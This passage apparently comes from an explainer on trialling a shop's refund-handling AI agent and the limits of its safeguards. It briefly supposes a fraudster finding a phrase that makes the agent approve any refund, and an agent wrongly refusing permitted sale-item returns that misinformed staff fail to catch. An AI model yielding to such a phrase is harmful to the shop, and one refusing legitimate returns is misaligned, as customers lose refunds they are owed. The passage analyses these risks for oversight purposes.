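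A trial that runs from January to May also misses the Christmas returns. If a fraudster finds a phrase that makes the agent approve any refund, ten people could claim up to $5,000 in a day before the limit of 30 requests stops them.

The rule works least well when all the shop's staff misunderstand a policy. If they wrongly believe that customers can't return sale items, they will mark the agent's refusals as correct in the evaluation, the live count and every audit. They would probably find out only when a customer who knew the policy challenged a refusal.
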